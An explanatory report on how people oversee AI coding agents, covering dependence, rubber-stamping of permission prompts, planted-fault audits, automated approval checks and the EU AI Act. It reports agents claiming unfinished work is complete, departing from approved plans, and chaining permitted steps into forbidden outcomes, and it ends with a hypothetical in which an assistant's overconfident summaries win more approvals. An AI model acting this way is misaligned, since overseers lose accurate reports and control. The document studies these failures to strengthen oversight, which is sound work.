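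Even the 6.1% is not a rate of addiction. The researchers left out the original scale's item about trying and failing to cut back, one of the most direct signs of lost control, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. On the other hand, the study may have lost some of the people most at risk, since those who dropped out before the follow-up had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition.

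Problematic-use scores correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with frequency of use (0.44). Some of the first correlation is automatic, because the problematic-use scale covers turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that heavy use alone will make a programmer with a list of bugs to fix lose control over their AI use.

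Software practitioners gave far more alarming answers to a questionnaire reported in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which had 119 participants. Ten of the questions were about how often they had experiences related to addiction, such as using the tools for longer than they meant to. On most of the ten, more than half of participants answered "often" or "very often". Participants commonly reported planning to rely less on the tools but failing to, and feeling restless without them.

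The same people gave much calmer answers in their own words. Asked how a day without these tools would affect their work, 45 said they would work more slowly or less efficiently, and 35 said it would make little or no difference. One would just switch to Google and the programming site Stack Overflow. Only a few mentioned an emotional reaction. De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that most of this use is habitual rather than compulsive.

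The questionnaire's wording may explain part of the contrast. On every frequency question, "very often" was the answer that suggested a problem, so anyone inclined to choose high ratings would look addicted. The open question asked only about work, so it could miss a developer who can do the job without AI but can't stop building apps at night.

### Late-night prompting

LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) gathers accounts from nearly a dozen professional and amateur developers, several of whom had disrupted their sleep. Chuck, a security architect, often codes with AI into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car at work. Naz Avo, who founded a software company, skipped sleep and felt guilty about closing the laptop. Dhyey Mavani, an AI researcher, attributes this behavior to a slot-machine effect, saying agents provide "constant, unpredictable micro-rewards"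 that keep people awake for one more prompt.

These accounts show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are, since a reporter looking for them will tend to find them. They also describe other motives. Chuck feels pressure to build a useful idea before somebody else does. Avo disliked leaving part of a daily usage allowance unused, which has more to do with how companies price their tools than with how often the tools succeed.

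Bhavin Sheth, another founder, almost contradicts the slot-machine hypothesis. Sheth used to stop work after getting stuck, but says that with AI "you just keep moving", and that it is easiest to lose track of time when things are working. If Sheth is right that steady success keeps people working, better assistants will make late nights more common. Under the slot-machine hypothesis, the pull to keep working should instead weaken as good results become more regular.

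Sheth and Avo also managed to cut back. Sheth set a fixed time to stop. Avo worked late for a couple of months, heard complaints from friends about never being available, and then decided to close the laptop by 6 p.m. every day. Keeping such a rule suggests they had not lost control, although people who had broken theirs might be less willing to talk to a reporter.

Late nights spent prompting could make people check AI output less carefully, even if unpredictable rewards aren't what keeps them up. Sheth's concentration was poor the next day, and Avo noticed better decisions the day after adopting the rule. A programmer who prompts until two in the morning may well miss an error in payment code at nine.

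### Feeling faster and being faster

People may also keep asking because an assistant seems more helpful than it is. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the METR trial that Thomas cites. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

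The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used tools such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind today's. But it shows that a feeling of progress can reward people for asking an AI for help even when their work is going more slowly. The feeling doesn't have to be intermittent to keep them using the tool.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable estimate from it, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026). If those developers were the ones who gained most from AI, the trial would underestimate its benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

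Other figures also need care. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns that some posts present an 18% gain as METR's new finding, though METR had drawn no such conclusion. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 20% speed-up, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI. He and his colleagues also cautiously estimate that AI raised output at one software company by 46%. That suggests a real benefit too, although merging more pull requests is not the same as finishing a given task sooner. All these figures predate the models of late 2026, so the gain today is probably larger.

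*METR's developer productivity research* describes developers as too reliant on AI to join a group that worked without it. Their refusal may be a symptom of dependence, but if AI now speeds up most of their work, they had a good reason to refuse, just as a carpenter might turn down a study that banned power tools.

### More use, little stated trust

Developers increasingly use AI agents despite serious doubts about them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026, in which 59% did. The paper also reports its own survey of 203 agent users, conducted that August and September. About half worked with agents daily, and 83% said agents reduced their workload. Yet 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure code, and 62% about unsafe commands.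 41% said agents often reported work as complete when parts were missing or broken.

Smaller surveys found similar doubts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced agent users in *Hedwig*. The users' most common worry, named by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that get through review.

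Some people keep using an assistant they distrust, which doesn't fit a simple account in which users believe whatever it produces. Irregular success may keep them asking, as it does gamblers, but continued use can also be sensible. In the earlier example, where a request takes 5 minutes and the task takes 30 by hand, a first request to an agent that succeeds half the time saves 10 minutes on average.

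Developers also report choosing not to use an AI agent, which suggests they have more control than the gambling comparison implies. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, tracked student programmers' eyes during two short tasks. The students gave the AI chat nearly 19% of their visual attention during mechanical work but less than 1% when they had to interpret a cryptic function, and they ignored some accurate suggestions.

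Stated distrust doesn't rule out excessive trust in practice. Someone can believe that agents often make mistakes and still feel sure about a particular change, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did with most of the faults they missed. None of these surveys had developers predict how many of an agent's next twenty outputs would be sound and then counted how many were. They record worries, which may come from news stories as much as from experience, so they can't show whether developers trust the agents they use too much or too little.

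Wu and colleagues also found no significant link between developers' concerns and their use of safeguards, such as restricting what an agent can access, in any of 80 comparisons. A manager who hears that the team is sceptical of AI therefore still knows little about whether anyone is checking AI output.

### Careful with code, careless with permissions

Developers say they check code fairly often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. But 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

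Developers take less care over what agents do along the way. When an agent asked to run a command, read a sensitive file or use an outside service, 64% of developers often approved at least one of these kinds of action without looking closely. The share was similar among careful code reviewers (61%) and everyone else (67%), and the difference was not significant. A developer can read every changed line and still miss a command that exposed a password, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

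These percentages are rough. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast, and the remaining respondents were volunteers. Their answers were self-reported, with no one observing their work, and "often" may mean every day to one developer and once a week to another.

Salerno and colleagues asked developers more specifically how they handled permission requests. The 107 who answered could choose several descriptions.

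| What developers said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 48% |
| They skim them | 34% |
| They approve them by default | 21% |
| They have become less careful over time | 34% |
| They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 77% |
| They look more closely at unexpected requests | 64% |

The first figure is probably too high. In Anthropic's test with professional testers, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. The groups are different, but it would be surprising if half of all developers read requests carefully when so few testers refused that command.

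### Habit, fatigue and reinforcement

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. One worried about permissions at first, but said the agent kept asking for similar things and "after that, I stopped caring". Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

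The reinforcement account can explain why a developer clicks "allow" without reading, since reading harmless requests never reveals a problem. Habituation can also explain it, because people stop noticing anything they see repeatedly, whether or not noticing it was ever useful. Fatigue would have the same effect by the end of a long session.

Knowing what restores attention could help distinguish these explanations. If habituation is the cause, an unusual request should make people look again at once. If fatigue is the cause, developers should read more carefully after a night's sleep. If reinforcement is the cause, careful reading should return only after it has caught a problem, although people can learn a separate habit for each kind of request. The finding that 64% look more closely at unexpected requests fits habituation best. The cost-benefit account fits the findings that 77% look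 more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining privileges, and that 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, where a mistake does less damage.

Thirty-two percent of respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. This supports the idea that good results reduce checking, but these respondents were describing a run of successes rather than an unpredictable mixture of success and failure.

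One of Salerno's interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern across their sample. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

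Hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve requests without looking may instead run into more trouble themselves, though a single survey can't show whether the habit or the trouble came first.

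### Plans, passing tests and deadlines

Developers also replace slow checks with quick ones. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Several assumed an agent would follow its plan, and one said of the steps after the plan, "I don't care what it does in between". Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd.

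These shortcuts save a lot of time and catch some faults. Reading a plan can reveal, before the agent writes any code, that it has misunderstood the job. But an agent can depart from its plan, and project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches in METR's comparison. A programmer who relies on both shortcuts may feel well protected against the missing spreadsheet row even when neither the plan nor the tests cover it.

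The developers did not use these shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Most also gave their agents small tasks, so there was less need to watch them work. The same shortcuts may be much riskier for people who give a 2026 agent a whole day's work.

Some developers had little choice but to trust the agent because they were working in an area they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". The review was careful, but people are less likely to spot faults in an unfamiliar language, even if they spend just as long reading it, so a review by a colleague who knew Go would have helped more than extra effort.

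Asking again also adds to the work of checking. Two interviewees said they had to review everything again after each attempt, because an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code. If each review takes 5 minutes, four requests for a fix create 20 minutes of reading. A user who keeps asking may therefore check each version less thoroughly just because there are more versions.

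People check less when they face deadlines. One developer Salerno interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". The developer would then try the program and release it if it worked. Others approved requests without much thought when they were in a hurry. Among survey respondents, 42% sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

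On the cost-benefit account, a deadline makes a minute before it more valuable than a minute after it. The 5-minute check described earlier finds 70% of faults, and each missed fault wastes 200 minutes. At a fault rate of 4%, the check saves 5.6 minutes of later repairs on average, so skipping it becomes sensible once a minute before the deadline is worth 12% more than a minute after it. At a fault rate of 20%, the check saves 28 minutes, so a minute before the deadline would have to be worth 5.6 times as much. Ordinary time pressure could therefore stop people from checking a fairly good assistant while barely affecting how much they check a bad one, even if the faults of both were perfectly regular.

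## What follows for human oversight

Telling overseers to be more careful rarely works. Urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention had no effect, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Remedies that change the work look more promising, but researchers have tested few of them with AI assistants.

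### Planted faults

Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a fake gun or knife into the scan of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial. Screeners find threats far more often than they would if only real weapons appeared, and their employer learns what share of the inserted threats they catch.

If the vigilance reinforcement hypothesis is right, finding faults keeps people looking for them. The detection dogs described earlier fit this hypothesis, since their searching recovered once the powder was common again. But the researchers had to use powder in 90% of trials, and employers are unlikely to plant faults that often.

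Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one could then take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. Errors can be planted safely in permission prompts by changing only the text that the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did in its experiment with dangerous commands. Planting a bug in code takes more care, since the system must restore the clean version if the reviewer misses the bug.

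If the employer in the payment example plants faults in 2% of outputs, the programmer finds a fault about once in 68 checks instead of once in 1,430. However, about 20 of every 21 faults found are planted, so the programmer may start to treat every find as a drill. On the cost-benefit account, planted faults give people no reason to check more unless missing one has consequences. Enforcing consequences requires monitoring people's checks, which Mitchell and colleagues warn is a form of workplace surveillance. They also warn that people may work towards whatever the employer measures.

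Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. If they also found ten real faults over the same period, they probably missed about four more. Usage records can't provide this estimate. It is only right if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

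A related proposal is to make people review a sample of output that software would otherwise handle alone. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, suggest this for submarine crews who oversee AI-generated security alerts. They expect it to keep operators' trust calibrated and to make the automation's reliability seem variable instead of constant, but they haven't tested it. Forced review doesn't make faults any more common. In the payment example, someone who reviewed 50 sampled outputs a week would find a real fault about once every 29 weeks. Sampling is more useful as an audit than as a way to keep people vigilant, because it doesn't depend on users noticing that something went wrong.

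A cruder way to keep people alert would be to make the assistant itself less reliable. In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught 82% of failures when reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. If the same catch rates applied to a coding agent with a constant fault rate of 2%, the user would miss 1.3 faults per hundred outputs. If the developer made the agent erratic and its fault rate averaged 10%, the user would be more alert but would still miss 1.8, and would have about eight to repair. The user would miss fewer faults with the erratic agent only if its average fault rate stayed below about 7.4%, and would still have more repairs to make. Planted faults work better because the system has a record of where they are and can remove any that the reviewer misses.

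### Practice with failures and manual work

Reviewers might learn to spot only the kinds of fault that their employer deliberately introduces. The nearest evidence comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the system fail to raise alarms, while others were only told that it could fail.

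People who had seen the system fail to raise an alarm relied less on its alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer problems. But they were no more careful with the system's diagnoses, and just as likely to act on wrong ones. By analogy, a code reviewer who practises on planted typing errors may still overlook code that fails to account for refunds. An employer could plant copies of faults that reviewers have missed before, but these would not include faults that nobody has discovered.

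In another process-control experiment with 24 people, exposure to failures during training made participants verify the system's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not eliminate complacency. The two results are compatible if people mainly learn to distrust the function they have seen fail. They also qualify the review's conclusion about training, because experiencing failures can reduce some forms of over-reliance even if no course prevents all of them.

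It is less clear how often people need such a reminder. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They report that bad experiences had the stronger effects. This supports exposing people to some failures early, but reviewers may return to old habits within months of training.

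Another option is to have people do the automated job themselves from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in three half-hour sessions of the three-task flight simulation. For the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the automation's failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. After the computer took over again, they caught significantly more failures in the remaining time. The method worked both when everyone took a turn and when only people who had been monitoring poorly did.

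Manual practice reduces output less than one might expect. Suppose a programmer produces five times as much with an agent as without one. Spending a tenth of the working week coding by hand then reduces total output by 8%, and the loss cannot exceed 10%, however fast the agent becomes.

The benefit of manual work may not carry over to software. Monitoring gauges by hand is practice for supervising a computer that monitors them, but writing code for a spreadsheet export is only partly practice for reviewing such code. The ten minutes of manual work may also have helped just by breaking the monotony, as a telephone call did for Mackworth's observers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for a different reason, which is to preserve the expertise people need to judge an agent's output. That benefit may take years to appear, so a 90-minute experiment can't test it.

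### Feedback, and judging before looking

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they received payment and immediate feedback. At work, though, giving such feedback requires someone to know the right answer.

Employers could give reviewers feedback on the faults they miss by having a second person re-examine a random sample of approved changes. If each re-examination takes 30 minutes and covers one change in twenty, it adds an average of 1.5 minutes per change, much less than reviewing everything twice. The first reviewer can then hear about a missed bug the next day instead of when a customer complains. For very rare faults, however, the second reviewer will nearly always find nothing, so most of the feedback would have to come from planted faults.

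Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, to prevent anchoring, in which a suggested answer pulls people's judgement towards it. A programmer could take a minute to write down what a function should do, since writing the whole function first would remove the benefit of using the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a programmer who had noted that a charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero could easily have exposed the fault. The writer could similarly note which facts will need a source before asking the chatbot for the bridge paragraph.

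Committing to an answer first helps only if people can produce a reasonable one. Users of the unreliable chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were still slightly better off overall. If committing first merely made people defend their own answers, they would lose that advantage, and the loss would grow as the chatbot improved. The interface therefore needs to make people investigate their disagreements with the chatbot. Users may also resist such an interface, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

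### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual permission requests. A plan shows what a series of steps is meant to achieve, but a single step can look harmless even when it completes something the user has forbidden.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier. The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

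| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

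Participants became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, not just more reluctant to approve requests in general. Their sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.3 with the first version to 1.8 with the last. Most of the gain came from adding information. Arranging it better may have helped too, but the adjusted estimate for that step ranged from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase.

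Showing the fullest screen for every prompt would be a poor choice in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, using it instead of the short description would take people almost five more hours per thousand requests and lead them to turn down dozens more legitimate ones. It would stop about one more unsafe action per 3,200 requests. The extra time and rejections are justified for sending financial records to an outsider, but not for listing the files in a folder.

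Yan's experiment with standing rules showed that people don't automatically become more careful when they see fewer requests. Approving a plan doesn't protect people when the agent departs from it, and reviewing the finished work as a batch may reveal the departure too late.

Plans therefore work best alongside firm limits on what the agent can access. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set such limits, such as confining an agent to one folder. But the limits tend to loosen over time, because every click on "always allow" widens them and nothing narrows them again.

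### Shorter sessions and fewer competing tasks

Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so ending every session after 50 prompts would still let most dangerous commands through. Breaks have few drawbacks and may help with long stretches of monitoring, but they don't solve the main problem with permission prompts.

Removing competing tasks could make more difference. People in the flight simulation caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only job. But many programmers use agents so that they can do something else meanwhile, and watching an agent for 44 minutes would waste much of the time it saves. It would be better to let the agent finish and then review its work with nothing else open. This suits code, where bugs can still be fixed afterward, better than actions that take effect immediately.

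Conklin and colleagues suggest adjusting the flow of alerts to the operator's workload. Their system would hold back minor alerts when a submarine's crew had urgent work, but would still interrupt when the vessel was more exposed to a cyberattack. A coding agent could similarly save routine questions until the programmer finished a function, but ask immediately about a live database. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that letting software handle more alerts during busy periods could itself get operators into the habit of approving whatever reaches them.

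Mitchell and colleagues would also assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the output. A coworker whose deadlines don't depend on the spreadsheet fix has less reason to hope that it works. But that coworker must first learn what the change is for, and will again feel pressure to approve it if the employer rewards the number of reviews completed.

### Automatic review of routine actions

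To address careless approval, Anthropic lets software approve most actions in Claude Code's "auto mode". An automated check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

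The main evidence comes from the experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Had they approved or refused each command that passed the check, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%. This suggests that a tired or hurried person who clicks through prompts might add little protection, though expert reviewers with a stake in the project might do better.

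The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded in a blog post the day after the announcement. He accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

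That 11% matters because agents take so many actions. If a company's agents propose a million commands a month and one in a thousand is dangerous, auto mode would let through about 110 of the 1,000 dangerous commands. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would let through about 860. Willison's objection is therefore a good reason to limit what agents can reach, but it gives little support for going back to manual approval.

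A blind spot in an automated check can affect every user, whereas a distracted programmer endangers one project, but the developer can correct the blind spot for everyone at once. After working with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced its check's miss rate from 12% to 7% on a set of deliberately difficult test cases.

Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable because only the user knows some of what is needed to judge an action. Whether an agent can safely delete a project's temporary files, for example, may depend on how the programmer works. They also note that as of April 2026 all 21 products they studied kept people involved in security, 15 of them by asking for approval during a task. Auto mode became a default four months later, so industry practice now gives their position less support. Users still have information that agents lack, but this favours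 asking them about their intentions and limits at the start over asking them to approve each command.

An automated check can make faults rarer or more common for the remaining human reviewers, depending on which actions it sends them. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. A person reviewing the allowed actions would encounter about one dangerous action in 9,000, compared with about one in 12 for a person reviewing the blocked actions. Laboratory findings suggest that people would be much better at spotting dangerous actions among the blocked ones, but they would never see the 11% that the check missed.

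Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is the hard case described earlier, in which faults are rare but very damaging, and automation makes them even rarer. These reviewers have the most to gain from planted faults, uninterrupted time and a screen that shows the combined effect of an agent's actions. Automation frees them from hundreds of routine prompts, so their employer can provide all three.

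People can also oversee the software over longer periods. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system in response. Someone who examines a month of blocked actions and reported damage has more problems to find than someone waiting for the next bad command. But systemic oversight can't prevent the first disaster, because it changes the system only after problems have appeared.

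### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal justice, and AI safety components in some regulated products. A coding or writing assistant doesn't count as high-risk merely because it makes mistakes.

The law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the output too readily.

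These duties don't apply yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025 timeline, updated October 2026). Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

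Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a risk that providers will treat their duty under Article 14 as just notifying overseers that automation bias exists. They also point out that the duty falls on providers, while the organisations that use the systems control the workload, training and incentives that help cause the bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because one wrong approval doesn't prove bias, and for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

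The experiments suggest that a general warning would achieve little. In Bahner and colleagues' study, people who had only been told that the alarms might fail relied on them more than people who had seen them fail. Specific warnings may work better, because Bowden's participants were better at detecting a failure when they expected reliability to be low at that moment. The duty to explain a system's limits may therefore improve vigilance more than the duty to make people aware of automation bias.

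Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection, in which overseers reject too many sound outputs. An overseer who rejects everything never misses a fault but makes the system useless, and people with a rightful claim to asylum or a school place may suffer. Any test of oversight should therefore count wrongful rejections as well as missed faults.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person independently caught a third of false matches, both would still miss about 45% of them. The true figure could be higher, because one person may well miss the same false matches as the other.

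Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a warning label and a stop button aren't enough. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control" that arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Measuring how often overseers catch faults would help to reveal this illusion. A provider or regulator could, for example, plant faults and count how many are caught.

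### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more, people practise less and lose touch with the details of the work, so they become worse at judging it. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that better automation leaves operators less prepared for the rare moments when they are needed.

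The cost-benefit account offers a more reassuring explanation for much of the decline in checking, since a programmer who skips checks that take more time than they save is using time well. But the calculation treats *d*, the chance that a check finds a fault, as fixed, and if Mitchell and colleagues are right, *d* falls when people stop checking.

The difference matters most for rare, severe faults. In the payment example, a check with *d* at 0.7 saves 14 minutes on average and takes 5, a net gain of 9 minutes. If a year without practice lowers *d* to 0.2, a check saves only 4 minutes. The programmer is then right to skip it, but the employer has lost the 9-minute gain on every output. Paying for practice could have prevented that loss. Less would be lost if the skill faded for ordinary code, where checking wasn't worthwhile to begin with. Employers therefore need only some people to stay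 good at checking the outputs that matter most.

The evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of losing focus, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They describe the brain finding as initial evidence, and people may think less while a chatbot writes for them without losing the ability. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That is a good reason to think oversight is demanding, but it doesn't show that overseers get worse with time. A better test would measure what share of planted faults the same reviewers catch at the start and end of a year.

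Careless approval could also make the assistants worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. Suppose one version of an assistant gets 90 of every 100 outputs right, and users catch 80% of its faults, so they approve 92 outputs. A second version gets 85 right but writes such confident summaries that users catch 30% of its faults and approve about 95 outputs. Training on approvals would favour the second version, even though about five times as many faults get past its users.

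Mitchell and colleagues say this feedback loop is possible but have not observed it. They propose training on approvals only after comparing them with an independent measure of how well people are checking. A developer could, for example, give less weight to approvals from sessions in which the user missed a planted fault.
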